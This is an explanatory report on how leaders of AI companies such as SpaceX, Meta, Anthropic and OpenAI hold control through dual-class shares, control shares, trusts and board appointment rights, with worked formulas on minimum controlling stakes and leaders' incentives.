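# When AI company leaders hold control without majority ownership: judging incentives, entrenchment and accountability

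## How leaders come to control companies they do not mostly own

A person or group can decide what a company does while owning less than half of it, or none of it. Several leading AI companies work this way. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, the rocket maker that also owns the AI developer xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seven co-founders and an independent trust divide control. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the commercial company and appoints and removes its directors.

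Economists and lawyers have studied control without majority ownership for about a century, mostly out of concern for investors, since leaders who own little of a company may waste or pocket its money. A bad decision at an AI company could also hurt people who never invested in it.

### Votes, money and the board

A share usually carries cash-flow rights, which are a claim to a fraction of the company's profits and value (also called the economic stake), and voting rights, which are the power to elect directors and decide other shareholder matters. The law does not fix the ratio between them. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* gives each share one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, and the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* permits classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers.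 A company whose classes carry different numbers of votes per share is said to have dual-class shares, even if it has more than two classes.

Suppose a company has 1,100 shares. A founder holds 101 with ten votes each, and the public holds 999 with one vote each. The founder casts 1,010 votes to the public's 999 and so wins every ballot with about 9% of the economic stake. The wedge is the gap between a holder's share of the votes and share of the cash-flow rights, here about 41 percentage points.

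Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board of directors manages the company or directs those who do, and the board normally chooses the chief executive. Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director with or without cause. But where one class of stock has the right to elect particular directors, only that class can remove them without cause, an exception that matters for AI companies.

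Shareholders' votes therefore determine who the directors are, and the directors choose the chief executive. If the chief executive also holds most of the votes, the board may dismiss the executive, but the executive can then replace the board.

A controller is a person or group able to decide shareholder votes or choose most of the board. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, said on the Council of Institutional Investors' podcast *Controllers Unbound with Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel* that in a company with a single class of shares, owning 51% guarantees control and owning about 30% gives control in practice. Delaware's statutory test is similar and does not require an economic stake. It covers anyone with a majority of the votes, anyone with the right to name most of the board, and anyone with at least a third of the votes whose managerial authority gives them equivalent power.

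Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website. Under the duty of loyalty, directors must not put their own interests first. Under the duty of care, they must inform themselves before deciding. When directors meet both duties, courts mostly leave business decisions to them. This is called the business judgment rule.

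Controllers also owe duties, which American courts began imposing in the late nineteenth century, as the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster recounts in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control*. Shareholders can enforce many of these duties through a derivative suit, a lawsuit brought on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or controller. But the Delaware Code makes a controller liable for damages only for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing lawbreaking or other intentional misconduct, or an improper personal benefit, so a controller who makes an honest but disastrous decision owes no damages in that capacity.

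These are Delaware's rules, and companies can move to another state. In a May 2026 guest essay, *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, Whitehead points out that Musk moved SpaceX to Texas, which has a "director-friendly" business court.

### From scattered shareholders to a founder's lock

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors, managing other people's money, would not watch over it as partners watch over their own. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means provided systematic evidence much later, in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They listed the largest shareholders of big American corporations and showed that top managers often held trivial stakes (Ma and Shleifer, 2025, *The Invention of Corporate Governance*). Managers held control because shareholders were scattered and no small holder had much to gain from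 organising the rest. Berle and Means saw these owners as effectively passive, with no real power except to sell, according to Dissent's *The Corporation in America*.

The book's underlying idea appeared a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931), which distinguished having an interest in an enterprise from having power over it. Owners had usually had both, but when a child inherits a business, the child's guardian holds the power. Means argued that, for practical purposes, whoever can actually select the board is in control.

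Means also knew that a controller could rely on unequal voting rights instead of scattered shareholders. When the carmaker Dodge Brothers issued stock in 1925, neither the preferred shares nor four-fifths of the common shares carried votes for directors. The bank Dillon Read invested less than $2.25 million in the voting shares and controlled a company worth $130 million. At the utility group Cities Service, a cheap class of preferred stock with a total par value of $1 million carried 27% of the votes and, in Means's judgment, virtual control over about $1 billion of assets. The New York Stock Exchange responded to non-voting common stock by refusing to list new issues of it.

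Managers who controlled companies by default could still be restrained. In an influential 1976 paper, Michael Jensen and William Meckling emphasised private checks on managers, including incentive pay, lenders and takeovers. A bidder who bought enough shares could install a new board. According to Ma and Shleifer, 143 of the Fortune 500 companies lost their independence during the takeover boom of the 1980s.

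This remedy fails against a founder whose special shares carry most of the votes. An outsider can buy every share on the market and still lose the election. Bebchuk told the Council of Institutional Investors that Zuckerberg controls Meta this way with about 12% of the equity. Bebchuk and his co-author Kobi Kastiel count more than 900 US public companies with a controlling shareholder of some kind.

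Some charters limit this control with a sunset clause, which ends the special voting rights after a set time, after a stated event, or when the holder's stake falls far enough. If one holder or group elects most of the board, however, stock exchanges let the company claim controlled company status, which waives some rules on independent directors.

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, tracks how common unequal voting has become. The table adds up his yearly counts of initial public offerings (a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange) by operating companies in the United States, taken from *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026).

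| Period | All listings | Dual-class listings | Dual-class, % of all | Dual-class, % of tech | Dual-class, % of other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 2,047 | 94 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 1990s | 4,092 | 332 | 8.1 | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| 2000s | 1,299 | 122 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| 2010s | 1,175 | 202 | 17.2 | 21.5 | 15.2 |
| 2020–25 | 730 | 211 | 28.9 | 45.4 | 21.5 |
| 2025 alone | 90 | 37 | 41.1 | 48.4 | 37.3 |

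Technology companies used to be less likely than others to go public with dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes. They are now more likely to, and close to half of those that listed in 2025 did so. More dual-class companies went public in the 1990s than in 2020–25, but their share of listings has risen because the number of single-class listings collapsed. The percentage also depends on the sample. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, put the 2025 figure at about 35% after excluding, among others, companies whose original owners keep their stake in a partnership beneath the listed company. The share has risen with or without these exclusions.

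One reason investors buy shares with so little say is that a founder with an unusual idea may need years of freedom from impatient shareholders. Adams and Ferreira take this argument seriously but note that the same arrangement also protects founders who are wrong. The danger is entrenchment, in which nobody can remove leaders even when they perform badly or act wrongly. Controlling the votes makes entrenchment possible but does not guarantee it, and the same study found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class firms stay in office longer than others.

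### Where a leader's power comes from

Leaders of AI companies hold power from at least three different positions.

Shares with extra votes can give a leader control without majority ownership. According to Adams and Ferreira, Musk owns about 42% of SpaceX's cash-flow rights but holds more than 80% of its votes, because insiders' shares carry ten votes each.

Anthropic's filing to go public creates a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no claim on profits, which a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

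**A leader may hold power with neither votes nor equity.** At OpenAI, the Foundation has the legal authority over directors, but Whitehead argues that operational power "lies increasingly with the CEO", Sam Altman, because the two boards overlap and many of their members joined after he was reinstated.

A leader whose power comes from shares with extra votes must still hold a block of shares, whose value rises and falls with the company. Power from a control share does not depend on such a block. Anthropic's co-founders also own ordinary shares, but they could give nearly all of them away and keep their say. The right to choose most of Anthropic's board belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, not to the holders of the control share. A reader who looks only for the largest block of votes would miss the trust's role.

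Power that rests on position alone is the hardest to identify, and the law now recognizes less of it. Courts used to look at a person's practical influence over a company. In a 1939 case, the Delaware court found that Charles Guth, president and chairman of the confectioner Loft, controlled the company when he took the chance to develop Pepsi-Cola for himself, though he held only about 11% of it. Laster regards this practical test as the dominant one for more than a century. Delaware's legislature adopted the narrower statutory definition in 2025. On its wording, the OpenAI Foundation counts as a controller, while a chief executive whose influence comes from the office does not. Whitehead's claim about Altman is an inference from board membership, so it needs to be checked against what OpenAI's directors do.

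### Who bears the loss

An agency cost is the loss to owners when those who run a company pursue their own goals. A restaurant manager who buys overpriced fish from his brother imposes an agency cost on the restaurant's owner. Ma and Shleifer sort agency costs into low effort, perks, growth for its own sake, and self-dealing like the manager's. Economists use the term "private benefits of control" for what a controller gains from control and does not share with other owners, such as power, prestige, pay or favourable deals.

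External harm is damage to people outside the company that the company does not pay for, such as when a dry cleaner pours solvent into the ground and contaminates the neighbours' well. A sole owner can cause this harm as easily as a hired manager. Owning the whole business removes the agency cost, because the owner pays for every indulgence, but it does not prevent external harm.

The damage most companies do to outsiders is limited, and regulators and courts have long experience of it. AI developers describe larger potential harms. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic, in its own filing, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders can lose only the money they invested, but people who hold no shares have no vote and no such limit on their losses.

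A measure against one of these harms can make the other worse. Suppose a controller holds back a profitable AI model for six months of safety testing. Shareholders who want the revenue could fairly call this an agency cost, since the controller is spending their money on a priority they do not share, but the delay may make the public safer. Letting those shareholders overrule the controller would then reduce the agency cost and raise the risk of external harm. In other cases, a controller might take a gamble that nervous investors would have stopped.

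Company law mostly protects stockholders. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other groups only so far as this serves stockholders' financial interests, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. In 2013 Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation, a form that both Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted. Directors of this kind of for-profit company must instead balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter.

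The balance gives directors freedom. In July 2026 a Delaware court considered a case about a student lender organised as a public benefit corporation, whose board had approved a deal that would raise two creditors' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders complained that the board had passed over more valuable alternatives. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not maximise stockholder value even when control changes hands, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) reports.

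The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* lets directors protect the public, but they owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they must weigh. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The neighbours with the spoiled well could not sue under this law unless they bought enough stock.

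So there are four questions to ask about any company of this kind. Who controls it, counting the right to choose directors as well as the votes? What motivates those people, given what they own and what else they want? Who can remove them, and has anyone ever done so? If nobody inside the company can or will, who outside it can stop them?

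## Finding out who holds the votes and the board seats

Public documents usually show who controls a company, but the reader has to do some arithmetic. The first step is to list every class of stock, with the votes and economic rights each share carries. The second is to calculate each large holder's percentage of all the votes and of all the stock. The third is to check separately who elects each director, because a charter can give the right to choose directors to a class that votes on almost nothing else.

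### The documents

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part is the prospectus, which describes each class of stock and includes a table listing the shares owned by directors, top executives and other large holders. The charter, attached as an exhibit, is the binding text. After the listing, an annual proxy statement updates the table before each shareholder meeting, and a Form 8-K reports important changes in between. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) used a 2012 prospectus and a proxy statement and 8-K from 2016 to work out how many shares Zuckerberg could sell without losing control of Facebook (now Meta).

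The latest prospectus matters because ownership figures can change between versions. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* used a preliminary prospectus, with a price range of $70 to $78 a share, and put Amazon's expected stake in Anthropic at about 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. Anthropic then sold shares at $83, and the final prospectus lists 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Those figures still exclude the extra shares that the underwriters (the banks that sold the offering) had an option to buy.

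The table of holdings also shows "beneficial ownership", which includes shares that a person can vote or will soon acquire, even if that person won't profit from them. Financial Express reports that the total for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes 4,621,120 shares that belong to donor-advised funds, a kind of charitable account. He votes those shares through irrevocable proxies, although the money has gone to charity. The table can also leave out shares held by a director's firm. Yasmin Razavi, an Anthropic director and a general partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, is listed with no shares because she disclaims beneficial ownership of the Anthropic stock that Spark's funds hold.

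### The smallest stake that keeps control

Suppose a controller owns all the shares that carry *k* votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. Let *s* be the controller's fraction of all the stock. The controller then has *ks* votes for every 1 − *s* votes on the other side. The two sides tie when *ks* = 1 − *s*, so the smallest stake that gives half the votes is

*s* = 1/(*k* + 1).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each, the usual ratio, and all other shares carry one, the founder needs one eleventh of the shares to hold half the votes. That is 9.1%, the figure in Morningstar's *SpaceX Misses the Spot for Governance-Focused Investors*. At twenty votes a share, it would be 4.8%. The imaginary founder in the section above, with 101 of a company's 1,100 shares, was just over the 9.1% threshold. With 100 shares, the vote would have tied.

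Non-voting shares lower the minimum stake needed for control. If a fraction *n* of the stock has no votes and the controller owns none of it, the minimum becomes (1 − *n*)/(*k* + 1), because only the remaining 1 − *n* counts in an election. Morningstar puts the non-voting Class C shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at around 45% of the stock, so a holder of all the ten-vote shares would need only 5% of the company. Alphabet's ten-vote Class B, which its founders and directors hold, makes up 7% of the share count. The one-vote Class A must then be about 48%, so Class B has 70 votes for every 48 in Class A, or about 59% of the total.

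The minimum goes back up when other people hold high-vote shares, since the controller has to outvote those too. If others own a fraction *b* of the stock in *k*-vote shares, the minimum is (1 − *n* + (*k* − 1)*b*)/(*k* + 1). This probably explains why Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that Zuckerberg needed 12.8% of Facebook in 2016 rather than 9.1%.

In April 2016 Facebook adopted a plan that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell two-thirds of his shares and keep control with about 4.3% of the company. Zuckerberg approved the plan with his own majority of the votes. Facebook shelved it in September 2017 when faced with a shareholder suit.

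The smallest stake a controller needs to keep control can be well below the stake they hold now, and it is easy to miss because companies do not have to disclose it. When Snap, the owner of Snapchat, went public in 2017, its two founders owned about 18% each. Snap's offering documents did not mention that the founders could sell down to 1.4% each and still control the company, but Bebchuk and Kastiel worked this out from the information in them.

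Bebchuk and Kastiel collected the governance documents of dual-class companies by hand to find out how small a stake each controller could hold and still keep a "lock on control", meaning more than half the votes or the power to choose most of the board. More than 80% of the controllers could keep it with less than 10% of the equity, and a "sizable fraction" could do so with less than 5%.

These counts describe what the documents allowed, and most of the controllers may never have sold that far. The counts date from 2019, before any of the AI companies in this comparison except Meta had gone public. The two professors are long-standing critics of dual-class stock, and the article discloses that Bebchuk filed an expert report in the lawsuit over Facebook's plan. That is a reason to treat their policy conclusions with care, though anyone with the charters can redo the arithmetic.

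### SpaceX and Meta: ten votes a share

SpaceX went public in June 2026 with one-vote Class A shares and ten-vote Class B shares. Before the offering, Mint reported that Musk held around 94% of Class B and roughly 85% of all votes. The offering added only Class A shares and changed his share of the votes very little.

Musk also owns a large share of SpaceX. Chowdhury (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*, puts his stake at 48.4%, while Adams and Ferreira give about 42%. The higher figure probably includes 1.3 billion Class B shares that SpaceX has granted him but that he will own outright only if he meets goals such as colonising Mars and building data centres in space, which the company itself calls "improbable". Morningstar counts 849 million Class A and 5,569 million Class B shares for Musk. Subtracting the 1.3 billion from both his holding and the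 total lowers his stake from 48.4% to about 43%, close to Adams and Ferreira's figure.

Musk can already vote the conditional shares, so they count toward his voting power, which is about 85%. He does not yet have the money from them and may never get it, so 42% or 43% is the better measure of his economic stake. The wedge between the two is then a little over 40 percentage points.

Musk could also widen the gap between his share of the votes and his share of the company by selling stock. Morningstar describes a case in which he sells 51% of his holding and keeps control together with the other Class B holders. Under the formula, he could sell much more. Class B is 44% of the stock, and others own about 6% of Class B, so Musk would need about 11% of the company to hold half the votes alone. This assumes that the Class B shares he sells turn into one-vote shares and that the other holders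 keep theirs.

Musk also controls most of the board seats at SpaceX. Class B holders elect a majority of the directors, according to ABC Money's *SpaceX Share Price Slumps After IPO Surge* (2026), and Musk holds nearly all of the Class B shares. The 11% minimum does not apply to those seats. As long as the charter keeps the class's right in force, he needs only more shares than the other Class B holders, who together own less than 3% of the company.

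Meta's Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten, and the two classes vote together to elect the whole board. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the company and has roughly 60% of the votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California* (2026). Those figures are consistent if all his shares are Class B and everyone else's are Class A, since he would then have 130 votes for every 87 held by others, or about 60%.

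Meta is bringing back a version of the plan it dropped in 2017. In October 2026 it announced a non-voting Class C stock that takes effect in January 2027. Every shareholder will receive one Class C share for each share held, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026). The plan was prompted by Proposition 40, a California ballot measure for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. Zuckerberg had warned Meta's lead independent director that the tax could force him to sell Class B shares and leave him with less than 53% of the votes, according to The Straits Times' *Meta offers Zuckerberg new shares to keep him in California*. He also told the board he was considering leaving the state.

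Once the new shares exist, half of Zuckerberg's economic stake will be in non-voting stock. He can sell a fifth of that stock immediately, which would cut his stake in Meta from 13% to 11.7%. The limits on selling the rest lapse over eight years, as long as he keeps leading the company. If he eventually sold all the non-voting stock, he would own about 6.5% of Meta and still have 60% of the votes. The smallest economic stake that gives a holder of all the Class B shares a majority of the votes also halves, from 9.1% to about 4.5%.

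Meta can also pay for its AI spending by issuing new Class C shares, which would reduce Zuckerberg's ownership stake but not his voting power. Class A shareholders did not vote on any of this because Zuckerberg's votes were enough to approve it.

### Anthropic: two special shares

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and only two of them carry an economic claim.

- **Class A** is the stock that the public can buy. It has one vote a share and a full economic claim.
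- **Class N** has the same economic claim and no general vote. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold it.
- **Class F** is the co-founders' single control share, with 50.1% of the general vote and no economic claim.
- **Class T** is one share, also with no economic claim, through which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board.
- **Class E** goes to employees other than the co-founders. It votes on a few limited matters and has no economic claim.

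The founders hold more than the familiar 50.1% of the general vote, because each of them also owns Class A shares. Financial Express lists between 237 million and 241 million of these shares for each founder after the offering, or 3.2% of Class A. Class A as a whole has 49.9% of the general vote, so each founder's shares carry about 1.6% of it. The seven founders' Class A shares therefore add about 11.2% to the 50.1% from the Class F share, for a total of about 61%.

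Each of the seven founders decides alone how to vote his or her Class A shares, and each has one vote on how to cast the Class F votes. No single founder controls Anthropic the way Musk controls SpaceX, but any four of the seven can decide the outcome of a general vote. Lichtenberg reports that if most of them cannot agree, the Class F share follows the split among the public's Class A votes.

The founders' 61% of the vote will probably shrink. Class N shares become Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so sales by Amazon and Google would spread the same 49.9% of the vote over more shares. If all Class N shares converted, the founders would have about 55%.

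Press reports of what the founders own are less reliable. One widespread figure is 22%. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian report on the founders' plans to sell shares, correctly describes it as 22% of Class A. If repeated without "of Class A", the figure seems to refer to the whole company, which is wrong because it ignores Class N. Amazon and Google alone own 28% of Anthropic, all of it in Class N. The shares that Nvidia, Microsoft and the other technology companies bought in the $26 billion private sale alongside the offering are also Class N.

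A better estimate requires the total number of shares, which can be roughly calculated in two ways. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, "about 5% of the company", into its own charitable fund. That implies around 17 billion shares before the offering, and the new stock brings the total to about 18 billion. Asianet Newsable gives a valuation of about $1.4 trillion at $78 a share, which also implies about 18 billion. The founders hold 1.67 billion shares after their sales, so they own roughly 9% of Anthropic. Since both totals are calculated from rounded numbers, 8 to 10% is a fair range.

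The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. Their Class F votes do not depend on a block of stock, so no formula sets a minimum stake for them. If all seven gave away 98% of their shares, as Lichtenberg reports they could, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still cast more than half the votes.

The founders hold 61% of the votes but do not choose most of the directors. Zinner reports that the general vote fills three of the seven board seats and the Trust fills the other four, one of which requires further approval.

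In Delaware, a merger or a change to the charter ordinarily needs the approval of the board and then of the shareholders. At Anthropic, either would therefore need the approval of a board on which the Trust chose most of the directors, and also the founders' votes. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's test for a lock on control, Anthropic has two controllers, which is awkward because lawyers designed the concept for one. The section on boards that can refuse their leaders discusses how independent the Trust is in practice.

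Palantir, the data-analysis company, set an earlier precedent for a special founders' share when it listed in 2020 with its own Class F, whose number of votes varies. Under the terms in its prospectus, Class F normally tops up the votes of three founders to 49.999999% of the total, as long as they keep 100 million shares between them. That minimum becomes a smaller percentage of the company's stock whenever Palantir issues more shares. The founders' ordinary shares count towards the 49.999999%, whereas those of Anthropic's founders come on top of the 50.1%.

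### OpenAI: no public prospectus yet

OpenAI is the hardest of these companies to check because there is no full table of its share classes, votes and holders, and there won't be one until it publishes a prospectus. It submitted an S-1 to the SEC in June 2026, but confidentially (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), so it can keep the document private until shortly before it starts to market its shares. OpenAI had not listed by November 2026. *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (Ryan) reports that the company is preparing to list in 2027, but quotes Brockman, its president, only as saying that it wants to go public when the time is right.

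Aguilar and Bracy (2026), critics of OpenAI who have read its charter, write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the OpenAI Foundation holds a special Class N stock. The stock gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase that the charter does not define. The Foundation's 26% economic stake is in separate common stock, so it could sell that whole stake and still choose the directors. Anthropic also has a Class N stock, but it is unrelated to OpenAI's and has no general vote.

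Aguilar and Bracy belong to a coalition that wants regulators to be tougher on OpenAI, and their article is an opinion piece. But they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the Foundation's formal power, since they complain that investors know too little about it. Their description also matches Whitehead's account of the Foundation's legal authority. Neither source shows what share of the general shareholder vote the Foundation holds, or who holds the rest.

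Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. That statement is now three years old, and his current stake is uncertain. A public prospectus would have to list the shares of every director and top executive, so it would show whether he owns any now.

### The four companies side by side

In the table, "general votes" means votes on matters that go to shareholders as a whole. The figures for SpaceX and Anthropic include the estimates above.

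| Company | Who has control | Economic stake | General votes | Who elects the directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk, through ten-vote Class B shares | About 42–43%; 48.4% with conditional shares | About 85% | Class B elects a majority, and Musk holds about 94% of Class B |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through ten-vote Class B shares | About 13%; could fall to about 6.5% if he sells all his Class C | About 60% | All shareholders with votes, so in effect Zuckerberg |
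| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, through one Class F share and their own Class A shares | About 8–10% together | About 61% together | General vote fills three of seven seats |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one Class T share | None | None | Trust fills four of seven seats |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, through Class N stock | 26% | Not public | Foundation, almost entirely |

Nasdaq's "controlled company" label doesn't show who chooses a company's directors. It applies to both SpaceX, where one man chooses most of the directors, and Anthropic, where an independent trust does. Anthropic expects to use the exemption that comes with the label for its nominating and governance committee, according to Financial Express's guide to the share classes, but says that most of its directors are independent.

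The right to elect directors does not include the right to run the company. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic's Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and must act through the directors it elects. OpenAI's Foundation must likewise act through its directors to dismiss Altman. At SpaceX and Meta, there is hardly any separation between electing the board and running the company, because the chief executive does both.

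## Working out what leaders gain and lose from a risky decision

Once it is clear who controls a company, the next step is to work out what those people would gain or lose from a given decision. A controller shares any change in the company's value with the other owners but keeps all of any private benefit. With a smaller stake, the controller bears less of the change in value but still keeps the full private benefit.

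### What a private benefit costs everyone else

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, modelled a controller whom nobody can remove and who owns a fraction *a* of the cash-flow rights. The controller chooses between two projects. One is better for the company. The other brings the controller an extra private benefit *B*, such as a contract for a firm the controller owns, but lowers the company's value by *L*. The controller's part of that loss is *aL*, so the worse project is the more attractive one whenever *B* is greater than *aL*, or

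*L* < *B*/*a*.

The largest loss of company value that the controller will accept is therefore *B*/*a*. Here it is for a private benefit of $0.5 billion:

| Controller's stake | Largest loss accepted | Controller's part of the loss | Other shareholders' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| 10% | $5bn | $0.5bn | $4.5bn |
| 2% | $25bn | $0.5bn | $24.5bn |

The controller breaks even in every row, so the last column also shows the net waste, counting the private benefit as a gain. Bebchuk and colleagues write it as *B*(1 − *a*)/*a*, where *B* is the private benefit and *a* is the controller's share of the stock. In their example, the private benefit is worth 3% of the worse project's value. A controller with half the stock passes up the better project if it is less than 3% better, and one with a tenth of the stock passes it up if it is less than 27% better.

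Halving a controller's stake doubles the loss they will accept for the same private benefit, so a drop of a few percentage points matters much more when the stake is small. For a $100 million private benefit, Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that a fall from 30% to 25% raises the acceptable loss by about $67 million, while a fall from 10% to 5% raises it by $1 billion. Halving Zuckerberg's 13% stake in Meta, as the new share plan allows, would raise the acceptable loss for a $0.5 billion private benefit from $3.8 billion to $7.7 billion.

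The same reasoning applies to a company's size. Suppose a controller gets a private benefit from an asset equal to 5% of its value. A controller with half the stock will let the company sell it once the price is 5% above its value, while one with a tenth will hold out for 45% above. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore expect small-stake controllers to expand their companies and hold on to cash. This incentive could help explain an AI company's plan for an enormous data centre, although fear of a rival could lead to the same plan.

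The law on self-dealing can keep a controller from giving in to the temptation the model describes. So can reputation, since investors will pay less for new shares if they expect the controller to exploit them. Reputation will matter more for a company that must keep raising money for computing than for one that can pay out of profits. Bebchuk and colleagues called their analysis "only a first step" and left measuring the actual losses to statistical work.

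### Private benefits at AI companies

Bebchuk and Kastiel count it as a private benefit when a strategy improves the controller's legacy or moves the world in a direction the controller favours. At an AI company, this may be the largest private benefit. Founders get it from moving quickly if they want to be first to build a very powerful system, or from being cautious if they want the technology to be safe.

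Anthropic's filing has an example of the second kind. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company chose not to develop image and video generators, which it calls commercially attractive, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. Anthropic also warns in the filing that such decisions may hurt the value of the ordinary stock. But a company short of computing power might make the same choice just to earn more elsewhere, so the choice is weak evidence of what the founders would give up for safety.

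Pay can create private benefits too. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that about a billion of the SpaceX shares Musk has yet to earn depend on a Mars colony of a million people. At the share price used to value his stake at $907 billion, those shares would be worth about $140 billion. A project that raised the chance of the colony by one percentage point would therefore add about $1.4 billion to the expected value of his pay. Even if the project cost SpaceX $3 billion, Musk would come out ahead, because his 42% share of that cost would be about $1.3 billion.

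What a leader gains or loses from a decision can also depend on trade with the leader's other companies. SpaceX and xAI together bought about $650 million of goods and services from Tesla, Musk's electric car company, in 2025. According to Reuters' *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*, this included $131 million of Cybertrucks at suggested retail prices, enough for more than a thousand of them. The retail price helps in judging whether SpaceX overpaid per truck, but not whether it needed that many.

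A much bigger arrangement benefits Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director. SpaceX disclosed more than $20 billion of lease obligations for AI equipment under agreements with Valor Equity Partners, the investment firm he founded. It paid $885 million under them in 2025 and nearly as much in the first two months of 2026. The terms may be fair, but a director with that much business at stake is poorly placed to say no to Musk, who controls the company.

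### Adding the people outside the company

The 2000 model leaves out everyone who owns no shares. The extension below includes them. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let *V* be the change in the company's value, *B* the leader's private benefit and *H* the external harm, all in billions of dollars. If the harm is uncertain, *H* is the expected amount, so a 1% chance of $3 trillion in damage counts as 30. The leader gives each dollar of harm a weight *w*, which reflects personal liability, reputation and conscience. (Damages that the company pays are already part of *V*.) The leader goes ahead if

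*aV* + *B* − *wH* > 0.

In this example, *B* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.05, so the leader feels five cents of every dollar of harm. The first decision below might be releasing a profitable model that also helps criminals break into computers. The second might be funding a money-losing project that makes the leader famous.

| Decision | Full owner | Controller with 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Value +10, harm 30 | 10 + 0.5 − 1.5 = +9.0, goes ahead | 0.2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.8, stops |
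| Value −5, harm 4 | −5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = −4.7, stops | −0.1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.2, goes ahead |

Both decisions do more harm than good, and each leader gets one of them right. The full owner refuses to lose $5 billion for fame but accepts harm for a $10 billion profit. The 2% controller has such a small share of either sum that the choice depends mostly on whether the private benefit is larger than the weighted harm.

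A small stake therefore gives more weight to whatever else the leader cares about, good or bad. The full owner would stop the profitable release only if they felt 35 cents of each dollar of harm. The 2% controller would stop it at a little over two cents, because they have so little profit to give up. But they also have little financial stake to restrain their vanity. If the private benefit of the release were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the 2% controller would go ahead after all.

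Investors who dislike dual-class shares often want leaders to own more of what they control. In the second case, a larger stake would protect both the shareholders and the public. In the first, it would align the leader with the shareholders at the public's expense, since anyone with more than 10% of the company would go ahead. A reviewer can't tell whether a leader is safe from the size of their stake alone, and also needs evidence about *B* and *w*.

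The weight *w* is the hardest to observe, because a leader who doesn't care about outsiders can still claim to. Choices that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it could have sold widely. To judge how much this decision shows about *w*, a reviewer would want to know how much revenue Anthropic expected to lose and how much fear of lawsuits or regulators influenced the decision.

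### Where the simple sum misleads

A small percentage of a very large company can be worth billions of dollars. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 1.3% of the company, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. If the company's value fell by $100 billion, each would lose about $1.3 billion. Salaries and bonuses matter little by comparison. Dario Amodei's pay for 2025, mostly stock and options, was nearly $18 million, or roughly a thousandth of the value of his shares.

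Bebchuk and Kastiel concede in a footnote that growth in a company's value can partly make up for a shrinking stake. Under the formula, a controller with a 2% stake and a private benefit of $0.5 billion will accept a loss of up to $25 billion in the company's value, which is half of a $50 billion company but only 2.5% of a $1 trillion one. But private benefits probably grow as well, since running a trillion-dollar AI company brings more power than running a smaller one. A person who already has $20 billion may also care less about another billion than about a place in history, which the model doesn't account for because it values every dollar equally.

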